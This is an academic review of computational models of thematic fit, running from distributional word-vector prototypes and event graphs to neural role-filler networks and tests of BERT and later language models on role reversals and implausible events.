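Averaging the vectors of a verb's typical nouns can work poorly when the verb has several senses. The typical nouns after "serve with" include "army" and "battalion" for military service, "salad" and "wine" for food, and "notice" and "order" for legal documents. Their average lies between the three groups and close to none of them. If the groups had nothing in common and were equally large, even a noun at the centre of its own group would have a cosine of only 0.58 with the overall average.

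Greenberg and colleagues sort the 20 typical fillers into between 3 and 10 clusters, make a prototype for each, and score a new noun by the nearest one. Clustering raised the correlation from .36 to .42 for instruments and from .23 to .29 for locations. On Padó's norms, it lowered the overall correlation from .53 to .50. The correlation for patients rose from .53 to .56, but the one for agents fell from .54 to .46. Greenberg and colleagues point to earlier findings that a verb's sense affects its objects more than its subjects. For example, the objects of "serve" can be very different, but its subjects are nearly always people.

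It is unclear whether the clusters represent senses. For "eat", the program sorted the typical instruments into four clusters. One contains hands, fingers, and tools such as forks, spoons and chopsticks. The largest is mostly food, such as bread, rice and cheese. The other two are small, with "family" and "friend" in one and "gusto" and "relish" in the other.

"Eat" has one sense here, and the program has separated real instruments from other things that follow "with". This improves the score for "fork", which is no longer compared with an average of spoons, friends and cheese. But "cousin" would also score well as an instrument for eating, because it is close to "family" in one of the other clusters and the method does not distinguish the cluster of tools from the rest.

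Another set of ratings also casts doubt on the explanation in terms of senses. Greenberg, Demberg and Sayeed collected 720 ratings of patients for verbs with one sense and verbs with several. Sayeed and colleagues report that clustering raised the correlation from .41 to .43 for verbs with one sense and from .66 to .67 for verbs with several. The single prototype already did better on the ambiguous verbs, and clustering helped both groups by about the same small amount.

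### Matching only the important contexts

Santus, Chersoni and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Thematic Fit with Distributional Feature Overlap*, object to the cosine because it uses every context of a noun, including those unrelated to the event. For example, contexts in which "ball" means a dance are irrelevant to "The player hit the ball". Their method ranks the contexts of the prototype and of the candidate noun by importance and keeps the top 2,000 of each. Each context that appears in both lists adds to the fit score 1 divided by its average rank.

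Suppose the top contexts, in order, are "object of slice", "object of devour" and "object of bake" for the prototype of things eaten, and "object of bake", "object of slice" and "object of decorate" for "cake". "Object of slice" ranks first and second, an average of 1.5, and adds 1/1.5, or 0.67. "Object of bake" ranks third and first, an average of 2, and adds 1/2, or 0.5. "Cake" scores 1.17, and a noun that shares none of the prototype's top contexts scores 0.

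Santus and colleagues also filtered the contexts by grammatical type. The best results came from keeping only subject and object relations for agents and patients, and only prepositions for instruments and locations. The best scores for the three methods are below, along with those of a combination that Sayeed and colleagues list, which averages the scores of Baroni and Lenci's model and a model built from automatically labelled roles.

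| Method | Padó | McRae | Instruments | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype (Baroni and Lenci) | .53 | .33 | .36 | .23 |
| Clustered prototypes (Greenberg) | .50 | .36 | .42 | .29 |
| Feature overlap (Santus) | .50 | .29 | .50 | .39 |
| Average with a role-labelled model (Sayeed) | .59 | .34 | .39 | .21 |

The McRae column here covers the full list of 1,444 ratings, so its values are not comparable with those for the 100 items above.

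Feature overlap did much better than the other methods on instruments and locations. Most of the gain came from the filter. Without it, the best overlap scores were .47, .27, .43 and .28, close to the .48, .26, .42 and .32 from a plain cosine on the same vectors. Santus and colleagues chose the filter and number of fillers for each set by testing the options on the same ratings used for evaluation, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

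By this time most researchers were using another kind of vector. Programs such as word2vec learn a few hundred numbers for each word by training to predict words from their neighbours. In a large comparison in 2014, Baroni, Georgiana Dinu and Germán Kruszewski found that learned vectors beat counted ones on most tests of word meaning, but not on thematic fit. The best learned vectors scored .41 on Padó's norms and .27 on the 100 McRae items, against .51 and .28 in Baroni and Lenci's original test. Sayeed and colleagues, who print the two older scores the other way round, apparently by mistake, suggest that thematic fit depends on linguistic detail that the counted vectors keep, such as which grammatical relation links two words. The learned vectors used neighbouring words without grammar, so their lower score on Padó's norms agrees with the results for "hunter" and "deer".

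### A slot is not a role

These models are evidence that a program can predict human ratings moderately well by counting, provided that it counts grammatical relations. Their correlations with human ratings are about .5 on the best-covered norms, well below the .7 or .75 at which people agree with each other, but the programs have no information about events beyond what sentences contain.

Grammatical relations only roughly approximate roles, however, as the lists of typical fillers show. Santus and colleagues list the most typical subjects of "cure", beginning with "treatment", "drug", "resin" and "doctor". Resin appears because it cures in the sense of hardening, and drugs appear because the subject of "cure" can be the medicine as well as the doctor. People rated doctors as very good agents of "cure", but the program compares them with a prototype that consists mostly of medicines. The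 typical locations of "walk" include "at time", "at night" and "in direction", because "at" and "in" introduce much besides places.

Passive sentences are a further difficulty because their subject is the patient. Baroni and Lenci handled them with hand-written rules. Asad Sayeed and Vera Demberg instead used a program that labels roles directly, marking the donut as the thing eaten in "The donut was eaten by Bob". The vectors built from its labels did slightly worse than Baroni and Lenci's on Padó's norms, at .51 against .53, and much worse on McRae's, at .24 against .33. The labelling program made many errors, so this is weak evidence against using roles. Averaging the two models gave .59 on Padó's norms, which suggests that each captures information the other lacks.

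FrameNet, a collection of about 3 million words in which people marked verb senses and roles by hand, gave Erk and colleagues cleaner data than the parsed corpus. Despite FrameNet's small size, their model chose the wrong noun in 16% of cases when it took its stored nouns from FrameNet, compared with 26% when it took them from the parsed corpus. The two versions were tested on different items, so their error rates are only roughly comparable. On the 100 McRae ratings, the FrameNet version did worse because FrameNet is too small to contain many of the verbs and nouns rated.

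"Arrest" is a harder case because its subject and object are both nearly always people. The prototypes of the arrester and the person arrested share most of their contexts, since people of all kinds speak, travel and work. "Cop" and "crook" resemble both prototypes, so the program has to rely on the few contexts that differ. Two of the 35 McRae items that the overlap model predicted worst involve "arrest", and others involve "admire" and "entertain", which also take people in both slots. Santus and colleagues attribute the bad cases to verbs that place only loose conditions on their fillers. That may be true of "admire", but it is unlikely to explain "arrest", for which people rated cops as very good agents and very poor patients. A handful of items cannot settle the matter, but researchers in the 1990s chose such verbs for reading experiments because being alive does not help to tell the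 two roles apart, which also makes the verbs hard for these programs.

### Updating the patient after the agent

All of these models give a verb one fixed set of expectations for each role. Sayeed and colleagues point out that cutting a cake and cutting a budget are both plausible, but that children do not cut budgets. A model with one score for "budget" as the patient of "cut" cannot lower that score when the agent is a child.

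Lenci (2011), in *Composing and Updating Verb Argument Expectations*, made the first attempt to do so with word counts, using the sentences about mechanics and journalists who check things. The program starts with two lists. One contains the objects of "check" with their scores. The other contains the nouns that occur as objects or other complements when "mechanic" is the subject, whatever the verb. It then combines the two scores of each noun by adding or multiplying them. Here are some invented scores:

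| Noun | Score with "check" | Score with "mechanic" | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| page | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| article | 40 | 2 | 42 | 80 |
| car | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1,200 |

Both methods rank the car first. Addition keeps the page as a fairly good candidate, because a high score with the verb is enough, but multiplication removes any noun with no link to the agent.

In the real data, the top objects of "check" were "site", "page" and "website", reflecting how much of the text came from the web. After the scores were multiplied by those for "journalist", the top objects were "article", "book" and "information", and with "mechanic" they were "car", "tyre" and "work". Lenci reports that the updated scores predicted how the agent changes the fit of the patient in the sentences from the reading experiment.

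The program doesn't need a sentence in which a mechanic checks a car, so it can handle combinations that are missing from the text. This is also a weakness, because the program combines what people check with whatever mechanics deal with in any way. "Book" may rank second for the journalist because journalists write books and other people check them. A high rank from multiplying the two lists therefore doesn't show that the program has learned what journalists check.

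Lenci's lists record which noun is the subject and which is the object. Chow and colleagues argued from the waitress and customer example that readers may not use this information at first. Chersoni, Blache and colleagues (2017) noted that nearly all earlier models had simply assumed a structured representation of events. They rebuilt a structured model and compared it with an unstructured "bag of arguments", in which a noun raises expectations for other nouns from the same events regardless of their roles. The two models should rarely disagree about what a mechanic checks, because in events involving mechanics and cars, the mechanic is far more often the one acting. Verbs like "arrest" would separate the models more clearly.

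### A graph of events

Lenci's method updates one role at a time. *A Structured Distributional Model* (2019), which Chersoni wrote with Santus, Lenci and others, extends the idea to whole sentences. The usual way to make a sentence vector was to add up the vectors of its words, which gives "The cop arrested the crook" and "The crook arrested the cop" the same result. The new model keeps this sum alongside a second part that represents what a reader would expect from the words so far.

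The expectations come from a graph that the researchers extracted from parsed text. Its nodes are words, and its links record which words take part in the same events, their grammatical relation and how strongly they are associated. As the program processes a sentence, each word activates its typical partners in the graph. "Mechanic" might activate cars and tools, and "check" might activate pages, oil and brakes. The program then ranks the new candidates by how well they match those already active, so brakes move up and pages move down. It ends with one vector for the words in the sentence and another for the event around them, including participants the sentence doesn't mention.

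Adding the event graph consistently improved on the plain sum of word vectors in two tests of meaning, with several kinds of vector. In one test, the program had to match a noun with a description, such as "telescope" with a device that astronomers use. The improvement is evidence that knowledge of typical participants adds information beyond the words themselves. It does not show that the graph needs roles, because a program can match "telescope" with astronomers without knowing which of them does the observing.

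### Ratings for whole events

The older norms could not test models like these properly, since every item has one verb and one noun. In 2018 Paolo Vassallo, Chersoni and colleagues published DTFit ("dynamic thematic fit"), a set of human ratings of how typical whole events are. The items come in pairs that differ in one participant, such as an actor who wins an award and an actor who wins a battle. Other pairs vary the agent, instrument, location or time.

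A battle suits "win" at least as well as an award does, so a model that scores only the verb and its object has no basis for scoring the award higher. It has to take the actor into account. Both events are possible, so a rule about what can be won would not help either.

DTFit tests whether a model combines the participants, but it does not control for every shortcut. Actors and awards often occur in the same texts, so a model could pick the award from that link without using "win". Bicknell and colleagues had checked for such direct links between agents and patients when they chose their sentences about mechanics and journalists. A stricter item would compare an award with something equally tied to actors, such as a script. Actors learn scripts and win awards, so only a model that combines the verb with the actor would get both right.

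## Neural networks that predict role fillers and missing words, 2016 to 2022

Lenci's program and Chersoni's event graph combine the participants in an event by rules that the researchers chose, such as multiplying two lists of scores. From 2016, researchers trained neural networks to learn the combination from text. Some learned from sentences in which another program had labelled the roles. Others, including BERT, learned from unlabelled sentences by filling in hidden words. Neither kind was trained on human ratings of fit.

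### A probability for every filler

Tilk, Demberg and colleagues (2016), in *Event participant modelling with neural networks*, built a network that receives a verb, any other participants with their roles, and the name of an empty role. It gives each of 50,000 words a probability of filling that role. For example, drinks are likely patients of "serve", but if the agent is a robber, the network should be able to give "sentence" a higher probability than drinks.

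The network was trained on about 138 million sentences, mostly from British web pages. A program called SENNA labelled the roles, and the researchers kept only the main word of each participant. The network learned by predicting one of these words from the others. It has labels for agent, patient, location, time, manner and the verb, and one more for everything else. Instruments have no label, so the researchers tested them with the label for manner.

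The same noun should lead to different predictions in different roles. A dog as agent makes "bark" likely, and a dog as patient makes "feed" likely. The network multiplies each number in a word's vector by the corresponding weight for the role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "dog" is (2, 1, 3), the agent weights are (1, 0, 2) and the patient weights are (0, 3, 1). The result is (2, 0, 6) for the agent and (0, 3, 3) for the patient. All roles share the original vector, so the network can apply what it learns about dogs in one role to the others. Sharing also reduces the number of parameters, from 179 million with separate vectors for every role to 26 million in the researchers' example.

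The network then adds up the vectors for all the participants it has received. From this total and the empty role, it calculates a score s for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(word | role, other participants) = exp(s(word)) / Σ exp(s(v))

where the sum runs over all 50,000 words v.

Giving the network the roles made words much easier to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. A network that saw the same words without roles had a perplexity of 473 on new text. The version of Tilk's network that reads the words in order had a perplexity of 238, and the version that adds them up regardless of order had 242. Some of the improvement is probably trivial, because the role alone shows whether the missing word is a verb, a place or a time.

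Probabilities are an awkward substitute for ratings. "Fire" and "blaze" mean nearly the same thing and should fit a role about equally well, but "fire" is more common and so more probable. The network's score for each word includes a constant that does not depend on the context, and these constants correlated with word frequency at .74. Tilk and colleagues set them all to zero before comparing the network with the norms.

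They had no such remedy for another problem, which is that the probabilities of all the nouns that could fill a role must add up to 1. If ten patients suit one verb equally well, each can have a probability of at most 0.1. If 500 patients suit another verb equally well, each can have at most 0.002, although people might rate all 510 nouns at 7. A correlation over a whole set of norms includes both verbs, so this difference can lower it. Vector models don't have this problem, because one noun's similarity to a prototype doesn't reduce another's. Tilk and colleagues suspected that the problem was why their network did no better than the older models on Padó's norms.

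### Scores against the older models

The table gives rank correlations with human ratings for Greenberg's word vectors, Tilk's network and a successor that Xudong Hong, Sayeed and Demberg published in 2018.

| Model | Locations | Instruments | Padó | McRae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg's vectors (2015) | .29 | .42 | .53 | .36 |
| Tilk's network (2016) | .44 | .45 | .52 | .38 |
| Hong's network (2018) | .46 | .48 | .53 | .43 |

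Chatbots that rate the items directly have since beaten these scores on locations and instruments (about .7) and on McRae's norms (.66), but have only matched the best earlier result on Padó's.

Even at the time, the networks were a smaller advance than the rows suggest. Tilk's gain over Greenberg's vectors was statistically significant for locations but not for instruments or for McRae's norms. On instruments, the feature overlap method, which uses no neural network, scored higher, at .50. The network's clearest success was on Greenberg's 720 ratings of patients, where it scored .61 and the vectors scored .48. (The .53 for Greenberg on Padó's norms is the score of the single prototype.)

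The network was designed to use several participants at once, which none of these norms tests. The sentences about mechanics and journalists do, and Tilk and colleagues scored the network on them in two ways. When they fixed the agent and the verb and compared two patients, such as a journalist checking spelling or tires, the network chose correctly in 44 of 64 cases, against 43 for Lenci's program. When they fixed the patient and the verb and compared two agents, the network was right in 53 cases and Lenci's program in 54. The network, with tens of millions of parameters, did no better than Lenci's program, which combines two lists of scores, although 64 cases are too few to reveal a modest difference. Both models probably do better when comparing agents because they score the same noun each time, so its frequency cannot affect the choice.

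### Predicting the role as well

*Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* points out another weakness in Tilk's network, which could represent "kid watches TV" and "TV watches kid" almost identically despite having separate weights for each role. The network also added up the participants without accounting for how many there were or how much each one mattered.

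Hong and colleagues gave the network a second task. It still predicts "knife" from "cut" and the instrument role, but it also predicts the role from "cut" and "knife". The two tasks share word vectors and most of the network, so training on one affects the other. The new version also adjusts each participant's vector before combining them, and it averages the vectors so that the result does not grow with the number of participants.

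Hong's network made its largest improvement over Tilk's on McRae's norms, from .38 to .43. This makes sense because those norms pair the same noun and verb in both roles, and predicting roles trains the network to make that distinction. On the test with mechanics and journalists, Hong's network was correct about 75% of the time. Both results have a caveat that became apparent only when other researchers retrained the network.

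### Better labels or more text

SENNA makes many mistakes. In *Thematic Fit Bits*, Yuval Marton and Sayeed asked whether better labels would help more than extra text. They relabelled the same sentences with newer tools, including a replacement for SENNA that scores 86% on a standard test of role labelling, where SENNA scores 75%. They then trained a network much like Hong's on different amounts of text with each set of labels.

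| Share of the text, labels | Roles predicted correctly | Words predicted correctly | ρ, Padó | ρ, McRae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, old | 93.3% | 8.2% | .52 | .31 |
| 1%, new | 96.6% | 14.2% | .49 | .34 |
| 10%, old | 94.2% | 9.4% | .52 | .40 |
| 10%, new | 97.2% | 15.4% | .52 | .39 |
| 20%, old | 94.5% | 9.8% | .52 | .43 |
| 20%, new | 97.3% | 16.2% | .54 | .43 |

The network does much better on its training tasks with the new labels than with the old ones. It does better with new labels on 1% of the text than with old labels on 20%. The newer tools also find more events in the same sentences (20.2 million against 16.9 million in the 10% sample), but this cannot explain the result, since the network trained on 1% of the text with new labels saw far fewer events than the one trained on 10% with old labels.

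Agreement with people hardly changed. More text helped on McRae's norms, whose nouns are rarer, and did little on Padó's after the first 1%. Better labels made no reliable difference to either. (Alshemali and colleagues list .43 as this network's score on Padó's norms, but the paper itself has .54.)

Marton and Sayeed also tried adding roles to the original set, which covers agents, patients and three kinds of modifier. Adding one more numbered role, whose meaning depends on the verb, raised the correlation from .48 to .51 on Padó's norms and from .32 to .33 on McRae's. Including every role raised the share of words predicted correctly from 14% to 18%, the highest in the study, but the correlation on McRae's norms was the same as with the original set. Some of the gain in word prediction must come from added roles that are easy to predict, such as negation and modal verbs, which only a handful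 of words can fill.

Unlike earlier work, the paper also reported how much the scores vary when the same network is trained again from a different random start. With 10% of the text and the old labels, scores on Padó's norms varied by about .03 either way. That spread is larger than the differences between Tilk's and Hong's networks on locations and on Padó's norms, and as large as their difference on instruments.

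### Where the knowledge sits

In the next study, Mughilan Muthupari, Samrat Halder, Sayeed and Marton used the same network to investigate why such networks perform as well with random initial word vectors as with vectors learned from billions of words. They compared random vectors with GloVe, a widely used set of vectors derived from counts of which words occur together. They froze the vectors in some runs and let training adjust them in others. They also removed parts of the network. Each version in the table was trained on 1% of the text, roughly two million events, and the scores are averages over five runs.

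| Version | Roles predicted correctly | Locations | Instruments | Padó | McRae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, adjusted | 96.7% | .25 | .23 | .53 | .34 |
| GloVe vectors, adjusted | 96.7% | .29 | .29 | .53 | .33 |
| Random vectors, frozen | 66.1% | .18 | .21 | .44 | .28 |
| GloVe vectors, frozen | 95.1% | .30 | .34 | .49 | .31 |
| GloVe, adjusted, without the role to be filled | 96.8% | .31 | .26 | .24 | .09 |
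| Adjusted vectors in a simpler network | 99.9% | .11 | .05 | .33 | .22 |

Word vectors that start random and are adjusted during training do as well as GloVe vectors on Padó's and McRae's norms. Two million labelled events are therefore enough to teach the network what it needs about these words without pretrained vectors. GloVe may still help with instruments, where the best score comes from GloVe vectors kept fixed during training.

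The result with frozen random vectors is more surprising. The vectors for "knife" and "sword" are arbitrary and no more alike than those for "knife" and "cloud", yet the network reaches .44 on Padó's norms. The knowledge must therefore be in the rest of the network. A likely place is the output layer, which has separate weights for every word in Tilk's design, from which this one descends. Those weights can record that "knife" often fills the instrument role of "cut", whatever vector represents "knife" in the input.

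Keeping the adjusted vectors and filling the rest of the network with random weights brought every correlation close to zero. This is weak evidence that the vectors contain little information, because random weights would scramble even informative input. A fairer test put the adjusted vectors into a simpler network and trained it. That network named roles almost perfectly, but its correlation with the ratings was only .33 on Padó's norms and close to zero on instruments. Muthupari and colleagues conclude that no single part of the network holds the knowledge. The result also shows that a network can do the training task well, naming the role of nearly every participant, and still be poor at predicting ratings of which participants fit.

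When the researchers removed the name of the role to be filled, the network had to predict a participant of "arrest", for example, without being told which role. Its correlation with human ratings fell from .53 to .24 on Padó's norms and from .33 to .09 on McRae's, but stayed about the same for locations and instruments. This is mostly because only Padó's and McRae's sets rate the same noun in more than one role of the same verb.

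Removing the roles of the *other* participants had almost no effect, with scores of .51 on Padó's norms and .32 on McRae's. But for these norms the network receives only the verb and the empty role, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. It does not show whether the network uses the fact that the waitress is the agent when it predicts the patient.

More training text did not always help. Word prediction stopped improving at 10% of the text. On Padó's norms the correlation rose from .53 with 1% to .56 with 10%, then fell to .37 with 40% and .34 with all of it. The last figure is unreliable because it comes from only two runs, but the drop at 40% is much larger than the variation between runs. On McRae's norms the decline is too small to be sure of. The researchers suspected that the network was comparing unrelated verbs, the problem Tilk had described, so they also computed correlations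 separately for each verb. These were .05 to .08 higher for the networks with the most text, but the decline remained. The researchers did not establish the cause. One of their guesses was that the network adapts more and more closely to its training text, which differs from the text Padó's items are based on.

Hong's results carry a caveat, because the scores depend on which moment in training is reported. When Muthupari and colleagues trained the networks on 20% of the text, the last saved versions averaged .52 on Padó's norms and .37 on McRae's. The averages were .59 and .43 when they instead took each run at the moment it scored highest on the norms, which amounts to using the test to select the model. They suspected that earlier papers had done this but could not confirm it. The difference of .06 or .07 is larger than Hong's largest gain over Tilk in the table of scores. On the mechanics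 and journalists, Muthupari and colleagues' own version was right 61% of the time even at its best moment, compared with the 75% that Hong reported.

These networks are evidence that ratings of about .5 can come entirely from a record of which words fill which roles, since the random vectors initially contained no meaning. As in Elman and McRae's simulation, though, the network was given the roles and did not have to identify them.

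### Role reversal in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, receives no semantic role labels, so any information it has about who did what must come from the sentence.

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, tested BERT with sentences from experiments on people. The most relevant are the role reversals of Chow and colleagues, such as the pair about the waitress and the customer. Ettinger hid the final verb ("served" in that pair) and added a full stop after the gap so that BERT would expect a single word. Because BERT splits some longer or rarer words into pieces, Ettinger kept the 88 sentences whose most popular human completion is one word in BERT's vocabulary.

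The test used two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. One measure was how often the model's guesses included the verb people most often supplied. The smaller model's top guess was that verb in 14.8% of sentences, and the larger model's was in 13.6%. The verb was among the top five guesses in 27.3% of sentences for the smaller model and 37.5% for the larger.

This is a strict measure, because people do not agree much on these sentences either. When Ettinger grouped the sentences by how strongly people agreed, the larger model's top five predictions included the verb people chose most often in 28% of the sentences with the least agreement and 53% of those with the most.

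The other measure tests roles directly. It compares the probability of the same verb in the two versions, which makes it fairer because the verb's frequency cannot affect the result. The smaller model gave the verb a higher probability in the right version in 75% of cases and the larger one in 86%, so BERT does use the order of the nouns.

The differences were often tiny, however. When Ettinger counted only cases in which the probabilities differed by more than .01, the figures fell to 32% and 43%. The share of people who supply the verb differs by .233 on average. Ettinger regards the threshold as generous, but it is stricter than it looks. A model that spreads its probability over many verbs might give one of them .008 in the right version and .0001 in the wrong one, and it would fail the test despite the eightyfold difference.

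Both BERT models ranked "served" as the most likely verb whether the waitress or the customer was acting. They gave it a much lower probability when the customer was acting (lower by .6 in the larger model and .37 in the smaller one), but neither ranked a more suitable verb above it. The larger model did better with a bear and a girl. It suggested "attacked", "killed" and "eaten" for what the bear had done to the girl, and "taken", "left" and "found" for what the girl had done to the bear. The smaller model suggested "killed" and "bitten" in both cases. Ettinger concludes that the models can tell the word orders apart but are weak in their knowledge of events or of what the roles imply.

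To see how much BERT relied on each noun, Ettinger replaced "customer" with "one" and "waitress" with "other", as in "which one the waitress had" and "which customer the other had". The table shows how often BERT's top five guesses included the popular verb.

| Nouns in the clause | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| both | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| without the object noun ("customer") | 26.1% | 18.2% |
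| without the subject noun ("waitress") | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| neither | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The smaller model does almost as well with one noun as with two, which suggests that it mostly predicts the verb from whichever noun it has. The larger model does better than the smaller one only when it has both nouns, so its advantage seems to come from combining the participants. With neither noun, both models still predict the popular verb in about one sentence in six, based on the rest of the sentence and how common each verb is.

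### Events that span two sentences

Another of Ettinger's tests requires an inference across sentences. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for some shelves and asks a neighbour if he can borrow "her ___". The larger model's top guesses were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". A person might borrow or use any of these, but none cuts wood. The model had used the sentence with the gap but not the event in the sentence before it.

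Over 34 such passages, both sizes of BERT had the expected word among their top five guesses 53% of the time. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, this fell to 36% for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one. Word order therefore matters, but the models still got many passages right without it. Ettinger notes that these passages tend to contain a give-away word, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess. A program that counts which words occur together would get them right too.

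BERT's handling of "not" supports the same conclusion. Given "A robin is a ___", both models preferred "bird" to "tree", and they still preferred "bird" given "A robin is not a ___". They did this for every simple sentence of this type. People's N400 responses show the same preference at first, but people who have time to think do not finish the negated sentence that way. With more natural sentences, such as one about how easy or difficult it is to quit smoking, BERT usually preferred the true ending whether or not the sentence contained a negation. Its training data may have included similar sentences, so this result does not necessarily show that it understands "not".

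### Putting the norms into sentences

Ettinger could use whole sentences because they came from the reading experiments. The older thematic fit norms contain no sentences, so researchers who want to use them with BERT have to write one around each item. Muthupari and colleagues refused to do this, arguing that an invented sentence adds context the raters never saw, which would invalidate the comparison with their ratings. The objection is partly valid for the published lists, but the raters had answered whole questions, so they had seen something like a sentence. The researchers also put BERT's vectors into their own network and got what they call dismal results, but they used only a few thousand training sentences, so the trial provides little evidence about BERT.

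Other researchers wrote sentences, hid the role filler, and measured the probability that a BERT-style model gave to each noun. Eleni Metheniti and colleagues did this in 2020 and also hid parts of the surrounding context, which is more drastic than Ettinger's method of replacing nouns with "one" and "other". If a model's preference for a noun changes when only the verb is visible, the other words contribute to that preference; otherwise, it comes from the verb.

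In 2021 Paolo Pedinotti and colleagues studied whole events by comparing transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, with Chersoni's structured model on the DTFit ratings. They then tested reworded and more tightly controlled versions of the items. DTFit needs such controls because models can use shortcuts, such as the link between actors and awards. Alshemali and colleagues describe the transformers' improvement over the structured model as moderate. That is a small gain given how much larger the transformers are, but unlike the structured model they did not use parsed text.

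## Impossible and unlikely events in sentence probabilities, 2018 to 2026

Because of reporting bias, the text that language models learn from leaves out many ordinary events and many odd ones. It may therefore contain as little about possible but unlikely events as about impossible ones. From 2018, researchers tested whether models can still tell the two apart.

### Swallowing candy, paintballs and desks

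Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, compare a man swallowing candy, a paintball and a desk. Candy is typical, a paintball is odd but small enough to swallow, and a desk is too big. Text often mentions people swallowing candy but almost never paintballs or desks, so a program that relies on which words occur together has little basis for ranking the paintball above the desk.

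To test this, online workers wrote down subjects and objects for 150 concrete verbs, chosen from 450 concrete nouns and including strange combinations as well as usual ones. A program joined their answers at random into triples such as "man swallow paintball", and five workers judged whether each was plausible. The final set has 3,062 triples, half of them plausible. All five workers agreed on 90% of the triples.

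The researchers trained a neural network on part of the set and tested it on the rest. Given only word vectors for the three words, it classified 68% of the triples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same design had been among the strongest at modelling selectional preference.

Wang and colleagues then gave the network facts about the nouns. Workers matched each noun to the nearest landmark on each of six scales, such as weight and rigidity. The landmarks for size were a watch, a book, a cat, a person, a jeep and a stadium. The network received the distance between the agent and the patient on each scale. A man is one step larger than a cat and three steps larger than an ant, which helps explain why a man can hug a cat but not an ant. These facts raised accuracy to 76%. Size or weight accounted for 60% of the corrected errors.

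Avoiding many of the remaining errors required even more specific facts. For example, an egg and a cup are about the same size and weight, but only the egg can sensibly be fried. When the researchers used more text to teach the network which things are edible, it learned what people usually do with things and began to misjudge other events. The experiment shows that word vectors did not give a small network enough information about size, but it does not prove that text lacks this information.

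### How reporting bias could hide unlikely events

How often an event appears in text depends on how often it happens and how likely people are to write about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nannies tutor boys 10,000 times and people write about one lesson in 1,000. Boys tutor nannies only 50 times, but this is unusual enough that people write about one lesson in 5. Both events appear in text ten times. Laptops never buy teachers, so that event appears only in jokes and stories. A model that learned from these counts could separate the impossible event from the other two, but would rate the likely and unlikely lessons as equally probable.

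A model could make up for some missing descriptions by generalizing. Someone who knows that people knit scarves can conclude that a dentist could knit one, without having read about a dentist who did. Ian Porada tested whether models do this in 2021 and included the work in the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. Systems built on language models such as RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, judged the plausibility of events such as "an X knits a Y" inconsistently when X and Y became more general or more specific.

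Knitting is less plausible for some kinds of people, such as infants, but a system that accepts a person knitting and rejects a dentist knitting has failed to generalize from people to dentists. Resnik's program was less prone to this error because it scored a noun by its best class, and a dentist belongs to every class that a person belongs to.

### The teacher, the laptop and the nanny

Kauf and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether language models distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones. They tested five models: BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019), GPT-2 (2019), GPT-J (2021) and MPT (2023). MPT was the largest, with 30 billion parameters. They excluded models trained further after word prediction because they wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches.

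Their minimal pairs come from three sets of sentences:

- The main set has 391 items. In 128 of them a living agent acts on a thing, as in "The teacher bought the laptop", and swapping the two nouns usually makes the event impossible. In another 129 both participants are living, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", and the swap makes the event unlikely. The other 134 are controls that are plausible either way, such as a cheerleader and a quarterback kissing.
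- DTFit supplies 395 pairs in which only the patient changes, such as an actor who wins an award or a battle.
- A set of 38 pairs swaps two living participants whose roles are clear, such as a cop and a criminal.

The main set also has a passive version of every item, which appears to be how the total reaches 1,215 pairs.

The researchers scored each sentence by adding up the log probabilities of its words. BERT and RoBERTa split rare words into pieces, and the later pieces can reveal the earlier ones, so the researchers hid the later pieces while scoring the earlier ones. The human scores are average plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the plausible sentence had the higher score.

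| | Possible or impossible (teacher, laptop) | Likely or unlikely (nanny, boy) | DTFit (award, battle) | Clear roles (cop, criminal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| MPT (2023) | 97 | 84 | 93 | 89 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 98 | 78 | 91 | 79 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 93 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 95 | 74 | 88 | 84 |
| BERT (2018) | 95 | 77 | 86 | 89 |

The models almost always gave a higher probability to sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" than to impossible reversals like "The laptop bought the teacher." When the reversal was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny," they averaged 78% correct, where chance is 50%. Older methods did worse. Chersoni's structured model got 90% of the impossible pairs right but did no better than chance on the unlikely ones.

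The perfect human score in the first column is less impressive because the researchers kept only raters who had scored the possible sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones. This and other checks left 658 of the 966 participants.

### Why the unlikely pairs were harder

People also distinguished the sentences in the unlikely pairs less clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the plausible and implausible sentences differed by 0.78 for the impossible pairs but only 0.38 for the unlikely ones. Some of the models' errors are therefore understandable. Most models scored "The dentist assisted the orderly" above the reverse, and so did the raters. But only one of the five models scored "The craftsman taught the trainee" above "The trainee taught the craftsman", although people easily recognized the first as more plausible.

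The pairs about cops and criminals help to separate the effect of unclear items from that of unlikely events. People's ratings of the two sentences in these pairs differed by 0.76, almost as much as on the impossible pairs, but the models averaged only 85%. This evidence is only suggestive because there are 38 pairs.

Rare words and the presence of two living participants also do not adequately explain why the models did worse on the unlikely pairs than on the impossible ones. The words in the unlikely pairs are less common than those in the impossible pairs, but the words in DTFit and in the pairs about cops are more common than either, and the models still did worse on them than on the impossible pairs. DTFit has a living agent and an inanimate patient, and the models averaged 89% there, compared with 96% on the impossible pairs.

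Kauf and colleagues suggest that the impossible sentences are easy for models because they break selectional restrictions, which models learn well from text. Readers also reacted sooner to someone inflating carrots than to someone chopping them with an axe. The researchers suggest reporting bias as the explanation for the unlikely events, but they did not test this by counting how often people write about boys tutoring nannies. The models may also confuse who did what when both participants are living, which would lower their scores even if their knowledge of tutoring were perfect.

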